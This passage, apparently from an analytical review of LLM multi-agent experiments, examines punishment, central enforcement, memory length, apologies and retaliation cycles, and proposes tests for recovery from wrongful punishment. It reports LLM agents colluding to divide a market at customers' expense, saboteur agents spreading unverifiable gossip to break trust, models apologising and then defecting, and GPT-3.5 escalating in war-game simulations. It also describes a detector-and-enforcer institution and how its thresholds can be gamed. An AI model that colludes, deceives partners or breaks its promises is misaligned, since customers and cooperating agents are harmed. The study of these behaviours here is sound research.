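Teo's study, from June 2026, is closest to the original human experiments. It tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, an older family of open models. The agents played in groups of four with 20 tokens each, and could spend 1 token to take 3 from another player. In the human benchmark, punishment raised final contributions by about 12 tokens. In the study's main comparison, punishment slightly reduced them at every model size.

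| Model size (billions of parameters) | Change in final contribution | Extra punishment per token contributed | The same, first round only | Correlation between punishment received and punishment given next round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.02 |
| 1.5 | −2.20 | 0.62 | 1.41 | 0.02 |
| 3 | −2.32 | −0.01 | 0.01 | −0.03 |
| 7 | −1.97 | 0.54 | −0.54 | −0.13 |
| 14 | −2.18 | 0.41 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
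| 32 | −0.51 | −0.25 | −0.30 | 0.04 |

At three of the six model sizes, agents that contributed more received more punishment. For the models with 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, this was true even in the first round, when there was nothing yet to retaliate against. Teo concludes that these models were targeting the most conspicuous contributor rather than retaliating. At 7 billion parameters, agents that contributed more received less punishment in the first round, and the largest model mainly punished low contributors. Teo treats the pattern as a secondary finding that needs replication.

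The last column is weak evidence that language models don't retaliate, because the experiment gave them little opportunity to do so. Agents were told that their targets would not know who had punished them. The prompts printed in the paper also don't include how much punishment an agent has received, and the earnings they list leave it out, so agents may not have known they had been punished.

This could also explain why punishment failed to raise contributions. If Teo's figures are in punishment points, each extra token contributed in a group of the largest models saved 0.25 points, just above the 0.2 that makes contributing worthwhile, but the agents had no way of seeing this incentive.

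Two further details weaken the results. The software recorded any answer it couldn't read as zero punishment. Teo argues that this has little effect on the slopes and correlations, but it would pull them towards zero. If it happened at random to 30% of answers, the slopes would shrink by 30%. The label also mattered: switching between "deduction", "fee", "points" and "punishment" changed the 14-billion model's final contributions by as much as 4.8 tokens, more than the option to punish changed them at any model size. With the word "fee", the 7-billion model contributed 16.0 tokens, slightly more than the 15.6 it contributed without punishment, so the finding that punishment never helps depends on the label.

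The other two experiments also prevented agents from retaliating against their punishers. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues gave the agents new identifiers every round, and Vallinder and Hughes never paired the same two agents twice. Researchers often design games this way to keep the analysis simple, but doing so removes the retaliation that Nikiforakis found most destructive. Most of the models tested are from 2024 or early 2025. It is still unclear how current LLM agents respond when they can identify who punished them, and a low rate of retaliation in these games is no reason to assume that they won't retaliate.

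### Leaving punishment to an institution

A central enforcer removes the most obvious target for revenge. It doesn't trade or store files, so an agent it has fined can't harm it by refusing to cooperate. It also imposes at most one punishment per dispute, whereas two peers might both conclude they have the right to punish.

*Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (Ng and Shen, 2026) compared several arrangements in a simulated market. Eighteen agents, all running DeepSeek-V3, each produced one of three goods and needed the other two. A unit cost 1 point to make and was worth 3 to an agent that could use it. Agents bartered, and could cheat by accepting goods without delivering their own. After rounds 50, 100 and 150, the researchers added agents that always cheated, until there were 16 of them.

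Four of the arrangements bear on who should punish:

- With peer sanctions, any agent could anonymously spend 1 point to take 3 from another.
- With a complaint court, an agent paid 1 point to accuse another. A guilty agent lost 5 points and the victim received 3, while a false complaint cost the accuser 2 more.
- Under central governance, a program watched all trades and moved offenders from a warning to fines of 2, 4 and 6 points, and then to a three-round suspension.
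- With mediation, two agents could let a neutral program complete their trade, so that neither could cheat.

The table gives the average points of an honest agent, added up over the rounds.

| Arrangement | First 50 rounds, no cheats added | All 200 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Mediation | 359 | 1,556 |
| Central governance | 318 | 1,288 |
| Communication only | 318 | 1,209 |
| Complaint court | 206 | 852 |
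| Peer sanctions | 189 | 685 |

Ng and Shen attribute the poor result of peer sanctions to free-riding, with each agent leaving the punishing to others. The first column makes this hard to believe. If nobody had used the sanctions, the market should have done about as well as with communication alone, but it was 129 points behind before the researchers added any cheats. Agents may in fact have sanctioned each other often. Each point spent destroys 4, so average spending of 0.65 points per agent per round would account for the whole gap. The announcements of anonymous sanctions may also have made agents less willing to trade. A count of the sanctions would help to test these explanations.

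The same reasoning applies to the complaint court. Ng and Shen suggest that the fee and the risk of a penalty deter victims from complaining. But a victim with a sound case gains 3 points for a fee of 1, and complaining is worthwhile if the chance of winning is above 60%. Real victims should usually have won, since the court consulted a public record of trades, and even if they were deterred, an unused court should do no harm.

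Ng and Shen ran each arrangement only once, so the smaller differences are unreliable, and the 6.5% advantage of central governance over communication alone could easily be chance. The losses from peer sanctions (43%) and the complaint court (30%) are large enough to take more seriously, but those results also need repeating. In a later test of mediation, Ng and Shen replaced the simple cheats with language models instructed to sabotage the market. The first version of these saboteurs raised honest agents' earnings by 14%, possibly because they added to trade.

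Later saboteurs were more effective because they targeted the agents' opinions of each other. They sent messages that cited a real trade and added a claim nobody could check, such as that a partner was saving its best offers for somebody else. In rounds 51 to 100, trades between honest agents fell by 28.5%. The saboteurs also flooded the market with bait offers, so the messages may not explain the whole drop. Still, when peers decide whom to avoid, a liar can get a cooperator punished without evidence of defection. An institution that acts only on recorded trades would ignore such gossip, but false records could still mislead it.

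Mediation worked best, and it involved no punishment. Where a neutral program can hold both sides' goods and release them together, preventing defection is better than judging it afterwards. The backup agents could exchange files through such a program, but it couldn't stop B from deleting A's file a month later, so they would still have some need for punishment.

### One detector for everybody

Ng and Shen adapted their governance program from *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), where it was designed to stop language models from colluding. In that study, two models acting as firms chose how much of two products to sell, and they tended to divide the market so that each dominated one product. The institution punishes this cooperation because it comes at the customers' expense.

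The institution consists of a public rulebook, which the paper calls a governance graph, and two programs that apply it:

1. The detector, called the Oracle, looks for suspicious patterns in the firms' public sales figures. It uses fixed thresholds, without a language model.
2. When it finds such a pattern, it opens a case with the evidence attached.
3. The enforcer, called the Controller, may then make only the moves that the rulebook allows. It begins with a warning that costs nothing, then fines a firm 35%, 75% or 100% of the round's profit, and finally suspends it.
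4. It records every step in a log that nobody can alter afterwards.

Without any rules, half of the 90 runs ended in severe collusion. A written prohibition in the models' instructions lowered the share only slightly, to 44.4%, while the institution lowered it to 5.6%. Collusion fell for all six combinations of models. This is good evidence that enforceable penalties can curb collusion when instructions alone do not, at least in a market this simple.

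It is harder to tell how many of the penalties were deserved. The institution acted in 81 of the 90 runs, issuing 303 warnings and 427 fines. Forty-three runs ended with no more than mild signs of collusion, so at least 34 of those had drawn a warning or a fine. Those firms may have been colluding until the institution stopped them, or they may have done nothing wrong, and the final outcome is the same in both cases. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues say they set the thresholds to keep false alarms low, and acknowledge that fixed thresholds can be gamed.

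The risk of wrongful punishment is easiest to see in the rule for ending a fine. A market's concentration index is the sum of the firms' squared shares, so it is 0.5 when two firms split sales equally and 1 when one firm has everything. The rulebook allows relief only when the index is at most 0.65, which means that neither firm may sell more than about 77% of a product. But a firm with lower costs will sell more even in honest competition. With the demand used in the study that this experiment replicates, each firm's competitive output is

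q = (2/3) × (100 − 2 × own cost + rival's cost).

| Cheaper firm's cost | Rival's cost | Cheaper firm's share | Index | Eligible for relief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50 | 64% | 0.54 | Yes |
| 30 | 50 | 75% | 0.63 | Yes |
| 25 | 50 | 80% | 0.68 | No |

The first row uses the cost difference from the original study, which leaves a comfortable margin. In the last row, two firms that compete honestly fail the test in every round. The only way they could lower the index would be for the cheaper firm to deliberately sell less.

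Ng and Shen's version has a similar problem. One of its triggers is producing less than half the normal amount for three rounds in a row. If an honest agent did this because others kept cheating it, the institution would punish the victim. A suspension also lasts three rounds, during which the agent may not produce anything, so an agent returning from suspension has automatically committed a new offence unless the program ignores those rounds.

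An institution with a bad rule harms every agent that fits the pattern, whereas a peer with the same rule harms only the agents it deals with. Centralising detection can also make random errors more serious. Suppose that five agents each have a 5% chance of mistaking cooperation for defection, and that punishment requires a majority. If their errors are independent, the chance of a wrongful punishment is only about 0.1%. A central detector with the same error rate would have the full 5% chance, and if it relies on a single log and a network fault deletes a hundred receipts, it may flag a hundred cooperators at once. Five judges reading that log would be misled by the same missing receipts. A designer can centralise the power to punish and still collect evidence from several independent sources, which avoids feuds without relying on one detector.

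### What an appeal can correct

An appeal is a second check only for agents already found guilty. In the earlier example of 10,000 acts, the detector punished 190 defectors and 490 cooperators. Suppose all 680 appeal to a reviewer that has the same 5% error rates but uses independent evidence. The share of punishments that are wrongful then falls as much as it would if the institution checked every act twice, but with 680 extra checks instead of 10,000.

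A small fee can discourage defectors from appealing. Suppose the fine is 5 points and the appeal fee is 1 point, which the institution refunds if the appeal succeeds.

| | Chance of success | Expected refund of the fine | Expected loss of the fee | Worth appealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperator | 95% | 4.75 | 0.05 | Yes |
| Defector | 5% | 0.25 | 0.95 | No |

Only the cooperators have a reason to appeal, so the reviewer handles 490 cases and no defectors escape punishment. This result depends on agents knowing whether they defected. B knows that it stored the file, but an agent whose disk failed without an error message might appeal in good faith and lose.

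Appeals do nothing about defections that the detector missed, and they can't fix a bad definition if the reviewer has to apply it. The low-cost firm in the last row of the table above would lose every appeal, because its market share really is 80%. So the reviewer must be able to suspend or change the rule, and someone should look for patterns across cases, such as repeated appeals from the same kind of firm. The institution also has to tell agents what they were punished for and on what evidence, so that wrongly punished agents know what to contest.

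Finally, an appeal is of little use after irreversible harm. An institution can refund a fine but can't restore forty deleted files, so it should delay a severe punishment until the time for appeal has passed. A short delay barely weakens deterrence for agents that expect a long relationship, but a defector that plans to leave after its next move will be gone before it is punished. For that case, the institution can take a deposit in advance, or freeze the agent's access during the review, as long as it can undo the freeze.

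## Keeping records and restoring cooperation

An agent can punish only the defections it has a record of. But a complete record also preserves defections that were accidental or have already been punished, as well as cooperative moves that the agent mistook for defections. Unless something removes or corrects these entries, they remain a reason not to cooperate. A designer therefore has to decide how much an agent remembers, for how long, and what its partner can do to get an old entry corrected or removed.

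An LLM agent's record is usually a list of earlier rounds in its prompt, and the designer decides how many rounds to include.

### GPT-4 and a single defection

In *Playing repeated games with large language models* (2025), Akata, Schulz and colleagues had models play ten-round games against each other and against simple programs. In the prisoner's dilemma, one program defected once and then cooperated in every later round, but GPT-4 never cooperated with it again. The study's 2023 preprint reports that this result held in several robustness checks, but that GPT-4 resumed cooperating from the third round when the researchers told it that the other player could make mistakes.

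*GPT in Game Theory Experiments* (2023) also found that in five-round games, GPT agents rarely went back to cooperating after a round of mutual defection, whether the prompt had made them selfish or concerned with fairness.

GPT-4's refusal looks like grim trigger, but the test can't show whether it came from a grudge or ordinary selfishness. The program went on cooperating whatever GPT-4 did, so defecting earned GPT-4 more points in every round (5 instead of 3, with the usual payoffs). The sentence about mistakes is better evidence of a grudge, because it offered an innocent explanation for the first defection without changing what GPT-4 could gain by exploiting the program.

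Newer models vary widely. Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026), in *From Apology to Action*, told agents that they had just cooperated while their partner defected, and then asked for their next move. The partner had usually apologised before the agent chose. GPT-5.5 defected in 2 of 60 trials, Claude Opus 4.8 in 28, Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39, and Mistral Large 3 in 59. A designer therefore can't infer a current model's behaviour from GPT-4's and has to test the particular model.

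### What a longer memory does

Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Memory Curse*, varied the length of the record directly. Copies of the same model played each other for up to 500 rounds and could see the last 0, 1, 2, 3, 5, 10, 20, 40 or 80 rounds. The researchers ran each combination three times, with seven models and four games:

- The prisoner's dilemma had payoffs of 300, 200, 100 and 0.
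- In the Public Goods Game, three agents each kept 1 point or put it into a pool, which grew by half before the agents split it equally.
- In the Traveler's Dilemma, two agents each claimed between 2 and 5 points. Both received the lower claim, and the agent that made it took a further 2 points from the other. Cooperating meant claiming 5.
- In the Trust Game, mutual cooperation paid 10 points each and mutual defection 4, while a one-sided defection could pay 20.

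The prompt told agents that there was a 99% chance of another round and that they should maximise their long-run total. In the prisoner's dilemma, these payoffs make cooperation worthwhile against grim trigger or tit-for-tat at any γ above 0.5, so impatience can't explain a breakdown. Agents also had to reason in writing before each move.

The table gives the percentage of cooperative moves with 2 rounds of visible history and then with 80.

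| Model | Prisoner's dilemma | Public Goods | Traveler's Dilemma | Trust Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 100 → 100 | 74 → 53 | 70 → 35 | 51 → 10 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 92.1 → 20.6 | 44 → 5 | 42 → 3 | 29 → 3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 100 → 100 | 75 → 4 | 93 → 13 | 93 → 7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 100 → 100 | 51 → 7 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 100 → 100 | 83 → 46 | 99 → 100 | 45 → 2 |
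| Mistral-7B | 97 → 85 | 75 → 50 | 25 → 17 | 38 → 35 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-32B | 100 → 100 | 99 → 98 | 89 → 8 | 98 → 98 |

Liu and colleagues count 18 of the 28 settings as cases where longer memory eroded cooperation. That count gives equal weight to Mistral-7B's 3-point drop in the Trust Game and GPT-OSS-120B's 85-point drop. In the prisoner's dilemma, cooperation declined in only two of the seven models. The other five cooperated almost perfectly with any memory length of one round or more.

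Models usually cooperated less with no memory than with a little. In the Trust Game, no model without a record cooperated in more than 15% of its moves. Where long memory reduced cooperation, much of the drop had already appeared with short records. GPT-OSS-20B's cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma had fallen to 36% with five rounds of history and 23% with ten, so trimming its record from 80 rounds to 20 would not have helped.

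All seven models are open, and several date from 2024 or earlier, so these percentages are weak evidence about the strongest current systems. Still, the results show that adding accurate information to the prompt can make cooperation much worse.

### How retaliation renews the record

A simple rule shows how this could happen. Suppose that two agents each defect whenever the other has defected in the last m rounds. With m = 1, this is tit-for-tat. With m = 2, one error by A in round 3 leads to the following:

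| Round | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's move | D (error) | C | D | D | D |
| B's move | C | D | D | D | D |

B punishes A for two rounds. By the time B could stop, A has started punishing B for the first of those rounds, which gives B a new reason to continue. Both agents forget everything after two rounds, but neither ever sees a clean record because each retaliation adds a new entry before the old ones expire.

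From there, the agents need at least 2m accidental acts of cooperation, in the right rounds, before both see m rounds without a defection. That is 4 acts for a two-round memory and 160 for an 80-round memory. Language models are rarely this strict, but an agent that is merely reluctant to cooperate after seeing defections would have the same problem to a lesser degree.

### Retaliation or lost foresight

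Liu and colleagues describe a similar process, in which an occasional stray defection provokes retaliation, the retaliation stays in the prompt for many rounds, and the agents settle into a hostile pattern. But the researchers think cooperation declines mainly because agents with a long record stop reasoning about its future benefits, rather than because they become more suspicious. Both explanations could be true, but a designer would change the record to address retaliation and change how the agent reasons to address lost foresight.

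The first evidence for lost foresight comes from Liu and colleagues, who counted words in about 378,000 pieces of written reasoning. As GPT-OSS-20B's memory grew from 2 rounds to 80, its use of cooperative words such as "trust" and "mutual" fell from 35.6 to 15.3 per thousand. Its use of suspicious words such as "risk" and "betray" fell only slightly, from 14.4 to 12.9. In the other four models analysed, suspicious words hardly changed and cooperative words fell by 7% to 36%.

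These counts don't rule out retaliation, because an agent can retaliate without using any suspicious words. In one game, Gemma explained its move in round 256 as "Maintain the mirroring strategy of selecting A1", where A1 means defect. In the published explanation, Gemma blames the other player's constant defection and uses no word from the suspicious list. Gemma also treats its partner's behaviour as fixed, though the partner is a copy of Gemma and may well be mirroring it in return. The loss of cooperative language could also be a result of the conflict, because agents that have been defecting for a hundred rounds have little reason to write about trust.

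The replaced-history test is the most directly relevant to record-keeping. Liu and colleagues kept 80 rounds in the prompt but replaced the older ones with invented rounds of mutual cooperation. The table shows cooperation rates in the Trust Game as percentages.

| Model | 80 real rounds | 40 invented, 40 real | 78 invented, 2 real | Only 2 real rounds shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 9.5 | 10.6 | 84.0 | 51.2 |
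| GPT-OSS-20B | 3.4 | 13.5 | 36.3 | 28.7 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6.9 | 31.6 | 97.4 | 50.8 |
| Llama-4-Scout-17B | 2.2 | 11.6 | 87.9 | 45.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 34.8 | 28.5 | 45.4 | 37.8 |

With the amount of text held constant, GPT-OSS-20B cooperated in the Traveler's Dilemma 41.8% of the time when all the invented rounds were cooperative, but only 3.1% when they included defections. This is good evidence that defections on the record cause much of the decline. Liu and colleagues also conclude that length plays no part, but their test can't show that because it didn't vary length.

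In the last two columns, agents with 78 invented rounds cooperated more than agents that saw only the two real ones, a difference the paper doesn't discuss. The invented rounds therefore did more than hide old defections. The models seem to continue whatever pattern they see, and a long friendly record raises cooperation as much as a long hostile one lowers it. Removing the old rounds without adding invented ones would have brought Gemma's cooperation back to about 51%, not 84%.

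Liu and colleagues also paired agents with different memories. In the Trust Game, across five models, the agent that saw 80 rounds cooperated 10 to 28 percentage points less than its partner, which saw 2. With Llama-4-Scout, the rates were 4% and 32%. Both agents had been through the same events, so this fits the idea that old entries discourage cooperation, but it doesn't show whether they provoke retaliation or crowd out thoughts of the future. The design may also be flawed, because the reported runs always gave the long memory to the second player and, according to the paper, payoffs in this game depend on each player's role.

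The Public Goods version avoids this flaw because all three players face the same payoffs. One long-memory agent among the three reduced the group's cooperation from 47% to 28% with GPT-OSS-20B and from 76% to 62% with Mistral-7B. But with Llama-4-Scout, cooperation rose from 83% to 89% with one such agent and to 90% with two. Liu and colleagues' claim that a single "grudge-holder" spreads distrust through a group therefore holds for only some models.

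In the no-reasoning test, agents gave their move without writing anything first. If lost foresight in the written reasoning caused the decline in cooperation, removing that reasoning should remove the decline, and in some settings it did. In the Trust Game with 80 rounds of memory, Llama-3.3-70B's cooperation rose from 7% to 100%. Across the 28 settings with that memory length, cooperation was higher without reasoning in 17, lower in 4, and 100% either way in 7.

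But cooperation still declined in other settings. Without written reasoning, Llama-4-Scout's cooperation fell from 43% to 10% in the Trust Game as its memory grew from 2 rounds to 80, and GPT-OSS-20B's fell from 97% to 25% in the prisoner's dilemma. However, the GPT-OSS models may reason before they answer even when told to output only a move. Constant cooperation without reasoning is also not necessarily forgiveness. Gemma never cooperated in the Public Goods game for most memory lengths, and always cooperated in the Traveler's Dilemma for most lengths, so it may just have been repeating a default choice.

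To try to restore foresight, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B on 1,751 pieces of forward-looking reasoning from the Public Goods Game. With 80 rounds of memory, its cooperation rose from 50% to 99.9% in that game, from 35% to 100% in the Trust Game, and from 17% to 96% in the Traveler's Dilemma. The transfer to other games is impressive, but 98% of the reasoning that passed the researchers' filter for forward-looking style ended in a decision to cooperate, so the model may have learned only to cooperate. Training also raised cooperation with a two-round memory, from 38% to 92% in the Trust Game, so it did not specifically repair the effect of a long record. Liu and colleagues don't report how the retrained model treats a partner that keeps defecting. If it still cooperates, the training has stopped it from punishing current defection as well as from retaliating for old defections.

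The differences between runs also point towards retaliation. With 40 rounds of memory, GPT-OSS-120B averaged 34% cooperation in the Traveler's Dilemma, with a standard deviation of 47 percentage points. One run of nearly full cooperation and two of almost none would produce those figures. Early accidents leading to lasting conflict would explain such a split more easily than a general loss of foresight.

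The evidence that recorded defections reduce cooperation is stronger than the evidence for lost foresight as a separate cause. But the experiment added no false reports or execution errors. The stray defections came from the models' own random choices, and every agent saw them correctly. The experiment therefore shows how a real defection can keep reducing cooperation after it has stopped being useful as evidence, but it doesn't show how much worse the effect would be if some of the entries were wrong.

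### Apologies

An agent can also try to change what an old entry means by apologising for it. But if apologies carried no penalty and always restored cooperation, any partner could defect and apologise in every round. With the usual payoffs, it would earn 5 points each time instead of 3, so an apology would need a penalty of at least 2 points to remove that gain.

Evolutionary models, in which successful strategies become more common over time, lead to a similar conclusion. Ufeoshi and colleagues cite several, including one that Martinez-Vaquero and colleagues published in 2015. In that model, apology and forgiveness can keep an agreement going after mistakes, even frequent ones, provided that the apologiser gives up enough for the apology to be sincere.

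Ufeoshi and colleagues tested what four recent language models do. Each trial worked as follows:

1. The researchers told two copies of a model how the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma had ended.
2. Each copy decided whether to apologise, and gave a reason and a message of up to 30 words.
3. Each saw what the other had sent.
4. Each chose its next move.

The study produced 8,640 two-agent records, using three sets of payoffs. In 8,160 records, apologising carried no penalty. In the other 480, an agent that apologised could also take over some of its partner's penalty points.

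GPT-5.5 and Gemini nearly always apologised after defecting, and rarely otherwise. Claude was less consistent, and sometimes apologised after mutual cooperation. Mistral apologised in almost every trial where it had cooperated and its partner had defected, as if it had been at fault. The table shows how often agents cooperated after a free apology, in percent.

| Model | After its own defection: apologiser | Partner | After mutual defection: apologiser | Partner |
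|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73 | 76 | 79 | 87 |
| GPT-5.5 | 96 | 66 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99 | 46 | 99 | 100 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48 | 21 | 49 | 50 |

Mistral defected in about half of the trials after apologising for a defection. After mutual defection, it cooperated much more often when it had not apologised (94%) than when it had (49%). In one set of 30 trials where one Mistral agent had cooperated and the other had defected, both apologised and then defected every time. Claude's apology for its own defection was a better sign of cooperation, since Claude cooperated in only 41% of trials when it didn't apologise.

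Gemini had the opposite problem. It almost always kept its word after exploiting its partner, but the partner cooperated less than half of the time. Both agents were copies of Gemini, so a model can evidently be reliable when it apologises and still not trust the same apology from another copy.

When payment was possible, all four models apologised in every trial after exploiting their partner, but they differed in how often they paid:

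| Model | Trials with payment (of 30) | Average payment | Apologiser then cooperates | Partner then cooperates | Both cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14 | 3.7 | 36% | 43% | 21% |
| GPT-5.5 | 29 | 4.4 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 8 | 5.0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 30 | 3.5 | 60% | 3% | 3% |

With Gemini, both agents cooperated in all 8 trials with a payment but in only 4 of the 22 without one, because the partner defected in the other 18. Claude showed the opposite pattern, with mutual cooperation in 3 of 14 trials with a payment and 9 of 16 without. Mistral always paid, and its partner almost always defected anyway. The models chose when to pay, so these comparisons don't prove what effect the payments had.

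Some of the defections after apologies may be due to confusion. The prompts called defection "Option A" and cooperation "Option B", and Claude and Mistral sometimes proposed choosing Option A together as a way to cooperate. An agent that proposes this and then picks Option A has misread the game rather than broken its promise, but a partner that sees only the moves would record a defection either way.

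Each record also covers only one staged step. The agents hadn't chosen the defections they apologised for, and the penalty points they accepted didn't affect any later total. The trial ended after one more move, so a retaliation cycle had no time to form and the study can't show whether an apology ends one. It does show that a designer shouldn't let an apology alone clear a record. Cooperation in the following rounds is better evidence and needs no interpretation.

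### Letting entries expire

The simplest fix is for agents to stop counting a defection after a set time. As the two-round example showed, this fails if each retaliation starts a new time limit. It works better if an agent ignores defections made in retaliation for its own, as contrite tit-for-tat does, or if it measures the time limit for the whole exchange from the act that started it. Both methods require a log that records which act each punishment was responding to.

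When records expire, a defector can wait until one defection is forgotten before defecting again. Suppose A overlooks one defection and forgets it after 20 rounds. If B defects once every 20 rounds, B averages 3.1 points per round instead of 3, and A averages 2.85. A designer might well accept that loss to avoid ever fighting over an accident. The danger is greater when the stakes vary, because B can behave well until its record is clean and then defect when A has the most to lose. Serious defections should therefore expire later than trivial ones, or not at all.

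If A's prompt holds only the last 80 exchanges, B can push a refusal out of A's memory by requesting 80 tiny exchanges the same afternoon. Making entries expire after a set number of days avoids this. Once an entry expires, A can stop using it in its decisions while an archive keeps it for people who later have to investigate a dispute.

### Summaries in place of transcripts

A summary could let an agent keep useful evidence without rereading every old defection. Liu and colleagues suggest summaries and selective forgetting as future work but tested neither, so their benefit is unproven.

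If A and B have been alternating refusals for a month, a summary stating that B refused half of A's files is accurate but makes B look like a defector. A more useful summary would add that each of B's refusals came straight after one of A's. It should also include when the last unprovoked refusal happened and how much of the evidence A has verified.

A partner can manipulate a summary by padding it with small acts of cooperation. If B stores 99 files of 1 megabyte and refuses one of 50 gigabytes, it has accepted 99% of A's files but only 0.2% of the data. Weighting each act by the harm or benefit it caused prevents this. If a language model writes the summary, B may also be able to influence it through its messages, for instance by attaching a plausible excuse to every refusal. The part of the summary that A uses to decide whether to punish should come from recorded acts, and A should keep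 B's explanations separate until it has checked them.

### Compensation

Compensation can make up the victim's loss as well as restore cooperation. With the usual payoffs, a defector gains 2 points relative to mutual cooperation and its victim loses 3. If the defector then gives the victim 3 points, the victim has lost nothing, and the defector has 2 points for the round instead of 3. The pair loses 1 point in total, compared with 2 if the defector instead accepts one round of punishment, as under contrite tit-for-tat.

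To discourage defection, the payment made with an apology must exceed what the defector gained. In two of Ufeoshi and colleagues' three sets of payoffs, mutual cooperation gave each agent 2 penalty points, while one-sided defection gave the defector 0 and the victim 10. The average payments in the table, from 3.5 to 5 points, would more than cancel the defector's gain of 2 but leave the victim at least 3 points worse off than under cooperation. In the third set, mutual cooperation gave each agent 5 penalty points, so an agent could defect, apologise, pay 4 points and still come out 1 point ahead. A partner that accepts payments this small will see more defections.

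As with fines, an unreliable detector raises the amount needed. To deter B, the payment must exceed 2/(d − f), where d is A's detection rate and f is its false-alarm rate. If d is 0.9 and f is 0.1, the threshold is 2.5 points, which is less than A's loss. If d falls to 0.6, the threshold rises to 4 points. A would then gain 1 point from every defection it reported and have a reason to report defections that never happened. To avoid this, B can pay A only what A lost and pay the rest to a third party.

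### Correcting a mistaken entry

If a recorded defection never happened, the right remedy is to correct the entry, whereas the other repairs all assume that the defection was real. Suppose that Monday's missing receipt finally arrives, and A can verify that B stored the file on time. A's log also contains B's refusals on Wednesday and Friday, which were responses to A's punishments. If A deletes only Monday's entry, the log still counts those two refusals against B.

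Once A learns that B did not commit the first offence, it has to revise every later judgment that relied on that mistake. A's refusal on Tuesday now counts as wrongful punishment, B's refusal on Wednesday counts as a response to it, and A, not B, owes compensation. A can make these corrections only if it recorded its reason for each punishment at the time. Otherwise, B's later refusals stay on record as offences even after A clears B of the first one.

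B can abuse this repair by giving a false explanation, so A has to check the explanation against evidence that B couldn't have produced if it had defected, such as a timestamp from a service that neither company controls.

A harder case is when B gives a true explanation for a fault it could have prevented. If verified disk failures go unpunished, B can save money by buying unreliable disks, and every explanation it gives will be true. A can respond by requiring compensation without punishing B, so that B still pays for the failures it chose to risk. A can also count the failures it excuses. One disk failure in a year is probably bad luck, but if disks fail every week, A has a reason to find another partner, even if B never intended to defect.

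## Testing for retaliation cycles before and after release

To find out whether two agents recover from a wrongful punishment, a tester can cause one on purpose. Waiting for an error to occur naturally takes much longer, and two tit-for-tat agents that rarely make mistakes would pass a short test. A planted error would expose their retaliation cycle within a few rounds.

### A test in five steps

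Each step adds one new difficulty, so a failure usually points to its cause.

1. Run the agent against a copy of itself without noise. If both copies are cooperating, any punishment is wrongful, and the fault lies in how the agent defines or detects defection. Grim failed at this point in Coins.
2. Insert one false defection and time the recovery. The tester changes a single entry in A's record, so that A sees a refusal where B stored the file, and leaves B's record alone. With an LLM agent, this means editing one line of the history in its prompt. The tester also runs the same game without the edit, for comparison.
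3. Vary execution errors and perception errors separately, for example at 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Contrite tit-for-tat recovers from its own mistakes but not from misread moves, and a test that mixed the two would give it a middling score that hid both facts.
4. Run the agent against agents that other people trained, including older versions of itself. This is where disagreements about fairness appear.
5. Add a partner that defects in every round, one that defects in every other round, and one that trains against the agent to find its weaknesses. Each should earn less than it would by cooperating, as amTFT's partners did in Coins. This step catches agents that passed the earlier ones by forgiving everything.

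Running known strategies first is a way to check the test itself. Tit-for-tat should pass step 1 and never recover in step 2. Tit-for-two-tats should do well until step 5, where the partner that defects every other round exploits it. If the results differ from these, the test probably has a bug.

Testers also need to repeat the planted error many times. If 1% of such errors lead to severe escalation, 20 runs have only an 18% chance of showing at least one case. It takes 299 runs to raise that chance to 95%.

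### Four measures and an invented log

In the following invented log, A and B each send the other ten files every night. For each file stored, the host loses 1 point and the owner gains 2. On night 2, B stores all ten files, but the tester hides four of B's receipts from A.

| Night | Files A refuses | Files B refuses |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 (four receipts hidden) | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 4 | 0 |
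| 4 | 0 | 5 |
| 5 | 6 | 0 |
| 6 | 0 | 3 |
| 7 | 1 | 0 |
| 8, 9 and 10 | 0 | 0 |

The wrongful-punishment rate is the number of wrongful punishments divided by the number of cooperative acts. If each agent's handling of one night's files counts as one act, the log contains 20 acts, of which 15 were fully cooperative. Only A's refusal on night 3 punished an agent that had cooperated, so the rate is 1/15, or 6.7%. Every later refusal responded to an actual refusal, so the rate includes the mistake that started the cycle but not the damage that followed.

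Recovery time is the number of nights from the error to the start of the first three nights in a row without a refusal. Here it is six, from night 2 to night 8. The period without refusals has to be longer than the longest time either agent might take to respond, or the tester may declare a recovery too early. Runs that end before the agents recover should count as failures to recover, because leaving them out would remove the worst cases.

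Growth per reply is the harm done by a reply divided by the harm done by the act it answers. The four ratios are 1.25, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.33. The conflict grew for two replies before it shrank, but the geometric mean of the ratios is 0.71, which suggests that it faded from the start. The tester should therefore report the largest ratio as well as the mean.

Welfare lost is the agents' combined payoff without the error minus their combined payoff with it. The owner loses 2 points from each refusal and the host saves 1, so the 19 refused files reduced the pair's combined payoff by 19 points out of a possible 200. B, which did nothing to start the conflict, lost 14 of those 19 points.

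### Early crisis simulations

Crisis simulations let agents choose how much harm to do, so they can show escalation that the prisoner's dilemma rules out. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of a model each run an invented nation for 14 simulated days. The agents chose from 27 actions, ranging from disarmament to a full nuclear attack. The researchers ran each of five models ten times in each of three scenarios.

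Each action received a severity score, from −2 for de-escalation to 28 for violence and 60 for nuclear attack, and the daily totals were averaged across nations. In the scenario with no initial conflict, GPT-3.5's score rose from 10.15 to 26.02, while GPT-4 took no violent or nuclear actions. Military capacity rose with every model in every scenario. In some runs, the score jumped by more than half in a single day.

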